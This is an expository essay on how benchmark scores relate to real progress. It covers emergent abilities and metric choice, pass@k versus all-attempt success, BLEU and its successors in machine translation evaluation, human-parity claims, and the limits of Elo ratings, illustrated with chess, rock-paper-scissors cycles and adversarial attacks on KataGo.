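Suppose that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average scores are 13.5%, 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%, which form a straight line. But each model scores either 5% or 90%, so a researcher with one model per size will see a jump somewhere. Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of models when they switched to a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

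They found the same split in a real language model, Qwen2.5, after resetting part of it at random and training it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 topics. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some models scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they hadn't learned to reply in the multiple-choice format. A sudden rise in scores on a knowledge exam can therefore come partly from learning the answer format.

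Other recent work mostly supports a mixed answer. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sharp gains during training to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to use for a task, based on experiments with models of 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds for each size. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, such as word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. In their November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden progress but not all. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

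Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that both sides are looking at the wrong evidence. In physics, a property is emergent if it allows a new and simpler description of a system. For instance, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking each molecule. An emergent property doesn't have to appear abruptly. They think that to show emergence in a language model, researchers would have to find such a simplification inside the network, which a curve of scores can't reveal.

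### When every step has to be right

Even when the choice of metric fully explains a jump, the jump may be what matters to the user. A program that copies ten-digit bank account numbers and gets 90% of the digits right sends about two in three payments to the wrong account. At 99%, it misdirects about one in ten. The bank's customers need every digit to be right, so exact match is a better proxy for their goal than digit accuracy, and progress toward that goal is sudden even though digit accuracy improves smoothly.

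The same holds for a program that fails if one line is wrong, so SWE-bench's all-or-nothing scoring is closer to what an employer wants than a count of correct lines would be.

Switching between the two kinds of metric can even reverse the ranking of systems. Suppose one system gets one digit wrong in every ten-digit number, while another gets half the numbers completely right and every digit of the others wrong. The first has the better average edit distance (1 versus 5), but the second has the better exact-match score (50% versus zero). This can't happen in the model with independent mistakes, because both metrics depend only on *p*. But real mistakes often come in clusters, so partial credit can favour a system that never gets a complete answer right.

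The smoother metric is still useful for forecasting. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills* that Schaeffer and colleagues hadn't explained how to predict when a metric would jump, so the abilities were "still unpredictable". A partial answer is to measure the success rate per token in small models, extend its trend, and calculate when *p*ᴸ will become noticeable. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a similar test. Researchers would use the confidence of models below the threshold to predict the model size at which the jump should occur, then compare the prediction with the observed jump. A break in the continuous metric itself would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

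### How averages smooth out jumps

A smooth curve can also hide sudden jumps. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and each of ten successive models masters one more task, going from 0% to 100% on it. The average score then rises in a straight line from 10% to 100%, although no single task improved gradually. For a customer who needs the seventh task, the first six models are no help, and the seventh does it perfectly. The average rises smoothly only if the jumps are spread across models. If five tasks depended on the same skill, the average would jump by 50 points when a model acquired it.

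Prediction loss is an average over an enormous number of prediction tasks. Barez and colleagues describe a theory by Michaud and colleagues (2023) in which a model learns many small skills, each perhaps abruptly. Some skills help with almost every text and others with very few, so they reduce the loss at different times and by different amounts, and the total loss falls smoothly.

Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured how well a model uses what it has read earlier in a text by subtracting its loss on the 50th token from its loss on the 500th, where it has much more text to draw on. During training, this difference changed abruptly, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

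Averaging over many models can also make sudden progress look smooth. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of public results, with 1,186 and 4,569 language models, and found no sharp jump with size on any of 12 benchmarks. This is good evidence that there is no single size at which all models gain an ability. It's weaker evidence against jumps within a family of models, because families that jump at different sizes would produce a gradual curve when pooled.

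### Success in any attempt and in every attempt

Researchers often let a model try each question several times, and then have to decide what counts as success. One option is to give a point if any of *k* attempts is right, a metric usually written pass@k. A stricter option is to give it only if all *k* are right. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the results are

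any: 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

all: *p*ᵏ

The second formula is exact-match accuracy again, with attempts in place of tokens. The table shows both for ten attempts.

| Success per attempt | At least one of ten | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | below 0.0001% |
| 10% | 65% | below 0.0001% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | above 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | above 99.99% | 90% |

Suppose each model gets ten independent attempts at a task, and successive models improve from a 1% to a 50% chance of success per attempt. The chance of at least one success rises from 9.6% to 99.9%, while the chance that all ten succeed rises only from near zero to 0.1%. As later models improve from 50% to 99% per attempt, the any-success score can barely rise, but the all-success score jumps from 0.1% to 90%. Researchers using the first score could report that progress came early and has stopped, and researchers using the second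 that it came late and suddenly, even though both groups scored the same answers from the same models.

Which count to use depends again on the goal. If the user has an easy and reliable way to recognise a right answer, such as a computer program that checks mathematical proofs, one success in ten attempts is enough. If the system has to act ten times in a row with nobody checking it, every failure matters, and a score that requires only one success is a poor measure of its performance.

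Real attempts at the same question are rarely independent, so it is worth reporting both how often at least one attempt succeeds and how often all of them do. Suppose two systems each succeed in 50% of attempts, but one has an even chance on every question while the other always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. Over ten attempts, the first system scores 99.9% for any success and 0.1% for all successes, while the second scores 50% on both. An average over single attempts can't distinguish them, even though the first system needs to become more reliable and the second needs to learn to solve new questions.

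### What the shape shows about distance

In the table for 100-token answers, a tenfold cut in errors per token raises the score from 0.003% to 37%, and a second tenfold cut raises it to 90%. The two cuts are the same size, although 0.003% looks hopeless and 37% looks like a little over a third of the way. The number of parameters needed for each cut depends on the exponent *a* in the power law. If *a* is 0.5, each cut takes 100 times as many parameters. If it is 0.1, each takes ten billion times as many. The score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether one more generation of models could close the 53-point gap between 37% and 90%, or whether closing it is practically impossible.

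The shape of a curve is more informative when compared with other measurements. If exact match jumps while the success rate per token rises steadily, the metric is the likely cause of the jump, and researchers can estimate when a longer task will become possible. If several continuous metrics bend at the same point, and the bend recurs with new random seeds, something in the models has probably changed. It would then be a mistake to extrapolate from results before the bend.

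Fully explaining why a curve looks smooth or sudden doesn't show whether the best possible score corresponds to the real goal. Switching from exact match to edit distance can change the curve's shape, but a perfect answer still gets the best score under both.

A network can also make progress while its accuracy stays flat. In small networks that learn arithmetic on remainders, accuracy on new problems can stay near chance for a long time and then rise sharply. Barez and colleagues describe work by Nanda and colleagues (2023), who looked inside such networks and found that the mechanism for solving the problems had been forming gradually throughout the flat period.

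Something similar misled GPT-3's developers. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. The developers suspected its architecture or training method and suggested a different design. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters. They also warn that an ability may appear suddenly and then level off before it is good enough to use.

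## Does a higher BLEU score mean that machine translation is nearing good translation?

For almost two decades, most papers on machine translation reported progress as a rising BLEU score. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced the metric in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* because human ratings were slow and expensive. Their idea was that the closer a machine translation is to a professional human one, the better it is. A program scores the machine's output by comparing it with one or more *references*, which are human translations.

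### How to calculate a BLEU score

An *n-gram* is a run of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, the scoring program calculates the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in a reference. These four shares are the precisions *p*₁ to *p*₄. The program clips the count, so an n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference. For example, if the reference contains "the" twice, an output consisting of "the" nine times has a one-word precision of 2/9 with clipping and 9/9 without it.

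The standard formula, as *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) sets it out, comes to

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^¼

The fourth root of the product is the geometric mean of the precisions. One low precision lowers it sharply, and a single zero makes the score zero. BP is the *brevity penalty*. Precision doesn't account for missing words, so without a penalty a program could score well by translating only the easy parts. If the output has *c* words and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* > *r* and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

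Suppose the reference is "The minister resigned on Monday because of the scandal", which has nine words. The output "The minister resigned on Monday" has perfect precision, but its brevity penalty is exp(1 − 9/5), so it scores 0.45. The table gives the scores of four outputs that are as long as the reference.

| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minister resigned on Monday because of the scandal | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 6/6 | 1 |
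| The minister resigned on Monday because of the weather | 8/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 0.86 |
| The minister resigned on Monday due to the scandal | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 0.51 |
| The minister stepped down on Monday over the scandal | 6/9 | 3/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

The last two translations are both good, but one scores 0.51 and the other scores zero. The translation that mentions the weather is wrong, yet it scores higher than both.

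Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU for whole test sets. It pools the counts from all sentences before calculating the precisions, so one unlucky sentence lowers the score only slightly. Pooling also evens out luck between two systems that write similarly. It doesn't help a system that habitually words things differently from the reference translator, because that system loses points on many sentences.

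### What a score of 1 represents

In practice, a system has to reproduce the references to score 1. Skilled translators score far lower. In the 2002 paper, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references on about 500 sentences of news, and 0.26 against two. The translations were the same both times, but the extra references contained more of the translator's wordings.

So a machine whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.25 on that two-reference test has probably become much better at translating. If its score rises from 0.26 to 0.40, it has overtaken the human translator on the metric, but the score can't show whether it translates better or only imitates the references more closely.

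A readable translation and gibberish can also get the same low BLEU score. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) pointed out in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that anyone can cut an output wherever two neighbouring words don't match the reference, then shuffle the pieces without lowering the score. "The minister resigned on Monday due to the scandal" splits into four such pieces, which can go in 24 orders. One of these, "due the scandal to the minister resigned on Monday", also scores 0.51.

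### Whether gains in BLEU were gains in quality

Callison-Burch and colleagues found that BLEU also sometimes ranked real systems incorrectly. In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation organised by the US standards agency, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. That entry was not fully automatic, since English speakers had worked from a machine's suggestions. BLEU also badly underrated a rule-based commercial system compared with statistical ones. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking small changes to one system or comparing systems built on similar principles, but not for comparing very different ones.

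*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that a few very bad systems could produce the high correlations between BLEU scores and human ratings that defenders of BLEU could cite. In an invented example, human raters give five systems 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74 points, and their BLEU scores, out of 100, are 31, 33, 30, 33 and 31. The correlation is zero. Adding a sixth system, with 40 points from the raters and a BLEU score of 15, raises the correlation to 0.98, although BLEU is still useless for choosing among the first five, the only ones anyone would consider using.

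Mathur and colleagues also looked at pairs of systems. They developed a way to count how often a given threshold for BLEU gains would lead researchers to accept a difference that human raters can't detect, which happens when the threshold is too low, or to reject a real improvement because the threshold is too high. These mistakes matter because research mostly advances by small gains over a strong rival, where BLEU is least reliable.

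The reference translations caused part of the problem. Human translators often stay close to the structure of the source text, which gives their work a style called *translationese*. For *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), Google researchers had linguists paraphrase existing references as freely as they could. With both BLEU and newer metrics, scores against the paraphrases agreed better with human ratings of English-to-German systems. Giving BLEU several references did not improve the agreement for high-quality output.

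People who see a reference translation make a similar mistake. According to *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), crowd workers tend to mark down human translations that diverge from the reference and favour literal machine output.

### The dispute over human parity

As systems improved, some researchers compared machines directly with human translators instead of using BLEU. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) claimed that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators on the WMT 2017 news test. Bilingual crowd workers scored single sentences. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and those of human translators.

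A small or noisy test makes that definition easier to meet. If raters prefer the human translation in 54% of 200 comparisons, chance could easily explain that preference. The same 54% in 2,000 comparisons would be strong evidence that the human translations are better.

Two groups re-examined the claim within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) showed professional translators a machine translation and a human translation of the same text, which was either a single sentence or an entire document. The translators judged which was better in either *adequacy* (how well the translation conveys the original) or *fluency* (how good the English is). Each row of the table is based on about 200 judgements.

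| Raters judged | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged single sentences, the difference in adequacy was small enough to be due to chance, which fits the Microsoft result. They clearly preferred the human translations when they judged whole documents. One likely reason is that the human translations were more consistent. If a program calls the same official "the director" in one sentence and "the principal" in the next, each sentence reads well alone, and only a reader of the whole article will notice the mismatch.

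In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally written in English. The machine was therefore translating them back into their original language, which is easier. When they counted only the sentences first written in Chinese, human translators outperformed the machine. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did when rating translations, and were better at telling human from machine work.

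Both studies found that the earlier test couldn't detect the differences that remained, though neither showed that the Microsoft system was bad. Bar-Hillel had similarly warned that the first problems to be solved are the easy ones. In response to both criticisms, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) now tests systems on whole documents first written in the source language, and mostly employs professional translators or linguists as raters.

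### The metrics that replaced BLEU

WMT collects new texts every year, runs the leading systems on them and has people rate the translations. In its main method, raters mark each error in a passage as minor or major, then give the passage a score from 0 to 100. Researchers judge automatic metrics by how closely they match these ratings.

The newer metrics fall into two groups. Trained metrics, such as COMET, xCOMET and MetricX, are neural networks fitted to past human ratings, and some, such as CometKiwi, need no reference translation. The other group uses a general language model as a judge, which usually finds the errors and gives a score. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) combined three trained metrics with two language-model judges for the 2025 automatic ranking and left BLEU out. They used a relative of BLEU, which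 matches runs of characters, only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, because nobody had established that the newer metrics work for those languages.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team, reproduces figures from WMT's 2026 comparison of metrics across eight language pairs. The table's middle column shows how well each metric correlates with human raters on differences between translations of the same passage. The last column shows how well it agrees with them on which of two systems is better, where guessing would score about 0.5. spBLEU is BLEU calculated on pieces of words, and chrF matches runs of characters.

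| Metric | Kind | Passages | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language-model judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | language-model judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| chrF | text overlap | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | text overlap | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| COMET (2022 version) | trained, with reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| xCOMET | trained | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | trained, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

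The language-model judges are clearly best. Surprisingly, spBLEU ranks whole systems better than three of the trained metrics meant to replace it. This result may depend on the references. According to WMT (2026), any references for that year's test would be machine translations that people had edited or software had selected, and text overlap may work differently with such references.

The trained metrics also have a weakness at the top of the scale. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) correlates the metrics' scores with human scores for the translations that raters liked best for each of 1,409 passages from the 2025 test. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. These metrics can separate usable translations from broken ones, but xCOMET and CometKiwi are almost no help in telling which of the good ones are better.

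Human raters don't always agree with one another either. When all the raters for a language pair scored the same passages in 2025, the correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese. The Tencent team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and their scores for the same translation typically varied by about 16 points. A metric can't match such ratings much more closely than the raters match one another.

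### Systems trained to please the metric

When a metric is better, developers have more reason to train their systems to score well on it. In 2025, Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Its developers had trained it on scores from xCOMET and a language-model judge. Human raters ranked it much lower, and for English to Japanese it shared eighth to twelfth place.

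The gap was largest for English to Egyptian Arabic, where raters gave the same system 3.2 points out of 100 and the human translation 78.5. Kocmi and colleagues observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, an error that metrics without information about the target language would probably miss. Of the systems that people rated for this pair, the four that automatic metrics ranked highest all scored below 4.

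Kanojia and colleagues ran into the same fault without training anything. They generated up to 26 candidate translations of each document and chose the best using trained metrics that need no reference translation. For 54 of the 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, the chosen translation was in another language, nearly always fluent Russian. They fixed this by subtracting points when a language detector found the wrong language.

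Language-model judges may also be biased. Tencent's evaluation suite averages the scores of two judges, one of them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That same model was the top-scoring translator on the team's general translation tests, with 94.1 points. With an OpenAI model as judge, it dropped to fourth, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI. The judges had different instructions, so the drop doesn't prove that DeepSeek's model favours its own translations, but it would be prudent to use a judge that isn't also being tested.

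### Choosing harder texts

Slator's *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* reports that by 2024, raters gave the top systems at WMT between 90 and 100 points in almost every case. The researchers it covers attributed these high scores to test texts that were "too easy".

For 2025, the organisers deliberately made the test harder. They used a model that predicts from the source text alone how well machines will translate it, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality. They did this for news, social media posts and transcribed speech, and checked by hand that the chosen texts weren't garbled. For speech, they discarded 90% of the documents. They took English news only from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than ordinary reports. For the human ratings, they then kept the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most.

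This restores the differences between systems, but it makes scores from different years incomparable. A score of 85 on the 2025 texts may represent better translation than 95 on the 2024 texts, so the yearly scores don't show how near the top is. The older sets remain in use alongside the new ones. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, describes a test set based on the 2024 texts as mostly "solved" and significantly easier than the 2026 test.

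Even when a modern judge does the scoring, a model can score well on an easy test and still make many errors in real use. Tencent's previous model averaged between 88 and 92 points out of 100 on FLORES-200, a standard test set, across 33 languages. In 5,000 samples from real use, the company found at least one accuracy error in 56% of the model's translations, and something missing or added in 21%. The next model cut the share of samples with omissions or additions by 74%. A customer who wants to use a translation without checking it would care more about these error rates than about the last few points on FLORES-200.

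### The best systems and human translators

*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations were in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs in 2024. A top group contains the best entry and any others that are statistically indistinguishable from it. In 2025, human translations were in the top group for 6 of 15 pairs, but the languages and texts had changed, so the two figures don't measure a trend exactly. The best system of 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, equalled or beat the human translation in ten pairs. The table shows human ratings out of 100 for some of those pairs and for others where the human translation scored higher.

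| Language pair (2025) | Best machine | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 |

Models have improved a great deal since then, so the machine scores are probably a low estimate of what current systems can do.

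The human scores underestimate what translators can do. The translations came from agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues note that such work doesn't go through the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets. Kocmi, the lead organiser, told Slator that the translators worked under time pressure and fatigue, and called claims of human parity unreliable. A machine that beats these translations is better than ordinary commercial work on difficult texts. That is a considerable achievement, and the goal for many customers, but it doesn't show that the machine is better than the best translators.

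The official ratings contain mistakes as well. A translation researcher reviewed the Serbian results and found non-existent words that raters had missed and correct passages that they had marked as errors. When the researcher rated 40 documents again, Gemini still clearly beat the human translation. The researcher also marked passages that departed from the original wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These passages made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. The highest share, 5.7%, came from a system in the middle of the official ranking that also made many grammatical errors.

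Rating translations by their errors gives no credit for that kind of skill. In 2025, literary texts scored higher than any other kind of text, which surprised the organisers. The texts may have been easy, since the English ones were two chapters of a single amateur story and the organisers had too few stories to select for difficulty. But the organisers also suspected the rating method, because a translation without errors can earn full marks even if it loses the author's voice. A perfect score would then mean that a translation is good enough for a manual, but not necessarily for a novel.

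## Does a higher Elo rating mean that a program is nearing perfect play?

Unlike BLEU, which compares a translation with fixed references, an *Elo rating* compares a player only with other players. Arpad Elo devised the rating for chess, and researchers now use it for many kinds of game programs and, in a closely related form, for chatbots.

If player A's rating is *d* points above player B's, A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

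*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Every 400 points of lead multiply A's odds by ten, so Elo is a log-odds scale. After each game, A's rating changes by *K* × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual result and *E* is the predicted one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives 16 and 32 as Elo's values for *K*. With *K* at 32, a player who leads by 400 points gains about 3 points for a win and loses about 29 for a defeat. Ratings stop drifting once players' total scores match the formula's predictions.

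| Lead in rating points | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

The Elo formula calculates a player's expected score from only the difference between the two players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool would change no predictions, so a rating of 2,800 has no meaning outside its pool. Like any log-odds scale, Elo has no maximum, although the expected score against a fixed opponent cannot exceed 100%.

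Suppose a program wins all 100 games against an opponent. If its true lead is 400 Elo points, the chance of that result is about 0.007%. The chance is 37% with a lead of 800 and 90% with a lead of 1,200. A larger lead always fits the result better, so there is no finite best estimate. The usual standard error, √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*) for a score *w* in *n* games, doesn't help because it is zero when *w* is 1. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) warns that error bounds based on it are accurate only if each side has scored more than four points. The 100 wins do support a lower limit, since the chance of winning every game is less than 5% if the lead is below about 600 points. To estimate the lead more precisely, the testers need a stronger opponent or many more games.

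*Perfect play* secures the best result that the game allows against any opponent, but it may not produce a large rating lead. Suppose that a game is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and that a strong opponent makes a losing mistake in one game out of ten. A perfect program wins that game and draws the other nine, for a score of 55% and a lead of only 35 points. If the opponent errs once in a hundred games, the lead is between 3 and 4 points. Shrinking gains at the top of a rating list could therefore mean that programs are close to perfect, or that they share weaknesses and fail to exploit one another's mistakes.

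### Chess ratings and the world championship

Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but his prediction had little to do with ratings. In 1958, Simon and two colleagues wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give computers the problem-solving power they needed. Dreyfus reported that their chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960.

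Programs later became good enough to earn ratings in human tournaments, which made their progress much easier to follow. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that programmers in the 1970s found that a program's rating rose almost linearly with search depth, by about 200 points for each extra *ply*, or move by one side. Even with a method for skipping hopeless lines of play, each extra ply meant examining about six times as many positions, so programmers looked for faster computers. A program from Northwestern University passed 2,000 points in 1979, and Bell Laboratories' Belle passed 2,200 in 1983. By 1990, Hsu and colleagues' machine, Deep Thought, had a rating of 2,552, compared with about 1,500 for an average tournament player.

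Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year from 1979 to 1990. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,800, which a straight line through the programs' ratings would have reached in about 1995. Deep Blue, the successor to Deep Thought, lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. The ratings gave a good forecast because the goal was to beat a player rated on the same scale. The scale was shared because machines and humans played one another.

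The rule of 200 points per ply was less accurate. Deep Thought, searching 750,000 positions per second, had performed at just over 2,600. Deep Blue searched about 200 million, enough for three more plies, so by the rule it should have been rated above 3,200 and scored more than 90% against Kasparov. Deep Blue won the 1997 match by 3½ to 2½, or 58%. Six games are too few to measure a rating precisely, but a gap that large suggests the rule had stopped working, at least against Kasparov.

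The experiments behind the rule had too few games to measure the gain from an extra ply precisely. Researchers had often made a program play a copy of itself that searched one ply less, and published experiments found average gains of 195 to 246 points per ply. But Heinz points out that these matches had only 16 to 80 games each, and a score of 76% in 20 games is compatible with a lead of anything from about 50 to 500 points. For a better test, he had the commercial program Fritz 6 play more than 17,000 games against itself, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. Each additional ply helped less than the one before. As both versions searched deeper, the version with the extra ply won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

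Simon's forecast was off by about thirty years, but in Rapaport and Simon (1998), an email exchange, he called the 1957 predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would have made them again.

Another prediction in that talk was that most theories in psychology would soon take the form of computer programs. Researchers with that ambition wanted chess programs to help explain human thought, but a high rating turned out to be a poor measure of whether a program did so. Hsu and colleagues said that their computer "does not mimic human thought". They belonged to what they called the engineering camp, which was willing to use whatever worked and had overtaken the researchers who tried to make programs play as people do.

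John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought the contest for ratings had harmed the science. In *AI as Sport* (1997), a book review for the journal Science, he recalled a Russian colleague's remark that chess was the fruit fly of AI. He wrote that chess research had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

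McCarthy pointed out that human players consider only a few promising moves. They also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each before considering how they interact. Early programs also discarded unpromising moves, but programmers abandoned this around 1969 because the programs sometimes discarded good moves and won more games when they examined every one. McCarthy proposed imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play almost as well as before, but programs built like Deep Blue couldn't search deeply enough. Ratings from ordinary chess can't measure that difference. McCarthy (2007) added in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that chess programs had substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding".

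The human champion's rating is no longer a useful reference point for programs. Kasparov (2018) wrote in *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning* that real competition between humans and machines ended soon after 1997, and that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. The best programs get their ratings mainly from games against other programs, so those ratings depend more on the choice of opponents.

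### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo assumes that differences in strength add up. If A is 200 points ahead of B, and B is 200 ahead of C, then A must be 400 ahead of C and is expected to score 91% against C, but real results don't always fit this assumption.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) studies rock-paper-scissors players who each have a favourite move. Suppose Rocky plays rock 90% of the time, Pia plays paper 90% of the time and Sid plays scissors 90% of the time, and each splits the remaining 10% equally between the other two moves. Counting ties as half, Pia scores 86% against Rocky, Sid scores 86% against Pia, and Rocky scores 86% against Sid. Each player averages 50%, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts a score of 50% in every pairing, far from the actual 86%.

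The ratings also depend on who else plays. If nine more players join who play exactly like Rocky, Pia has ten opponents she usually beats, and Sid has ten who usually beat him. If everyone plays everyone, the fitted Elo ratings put Pia about 440 points above Sid. The formula then predicts that Pia will score 93% against Sid, although Sid still scores 86% against her. Balduzzi and colleagues warn about this kind of inflation because some training methods use Elo ratings to decide which versions of a program to keep.

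A perfect player of this game picks each move with probability one third, and so has an expected score of exactly 50% against any opponent. In the enlarged tournament, this player would get the same rating as Rocky and finish about 200 points below Pia. Here a higher rating means that a player is better at beating the people who happened to enter, and the top-rated player is some way from perfect play.

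Cycles also occur in serious games such as Go. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to results from the Go program Zen and seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. They then looked closely at Zen and two of the AlphaGo versions. One version relied on a network that estimates who is winning (the value version), and the other on a network that proposes moves (the policy version).

| Pairing | Actual score of the first | Elo's prediction |
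|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues' alternative, which gives each player two more numbers to describe how its style interacts with other players' styles, predicted the right favourite in all three.

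How common such cycles are depends on the game and on the players' strength. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions StarCraft II, a video game of war and resource management, as one with cyclic elements. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted cycles in human games from two online chess servers and found that they were most common among middling players and rarer near the top. If the same pattern holds for programs, Elo should be most reliable for the strongest ones.

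### Beating a superhuman Go program

Experiments on Go gave a strong counterexample. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs, called *adversaries*, solely to beat it. An adversary repeatedly played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't read the network's parameters.

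The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this with a simple rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played, so they trained a second one with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture.

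The table gives the second adversary's results against KataGo without the rule about passing. *Visits* measure how much KataGo searches before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

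A score of 97.3% corresponds to a lead of more than 600 Elo points. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. A Go expert on the team learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage.

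An Elo rating depends on who is in the pool of players, so *exploitability* is a better measure of the distance to perfect play. It is the amount by which the best possible opponent would do better against a program than against a perfect player, so a perfect player's exploitability is zero. Nobody can calculate it exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² positions, but a successful adversary gives a lower bound. Adversaries showed that KataGo's exploitability was large, although its rating was superhuman.

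KataGo's rating was still a good guide to its results against people who played normally, since they had failed to find the weakness in years of play, but a poor one against an opponent who was looking for a weakness.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits.

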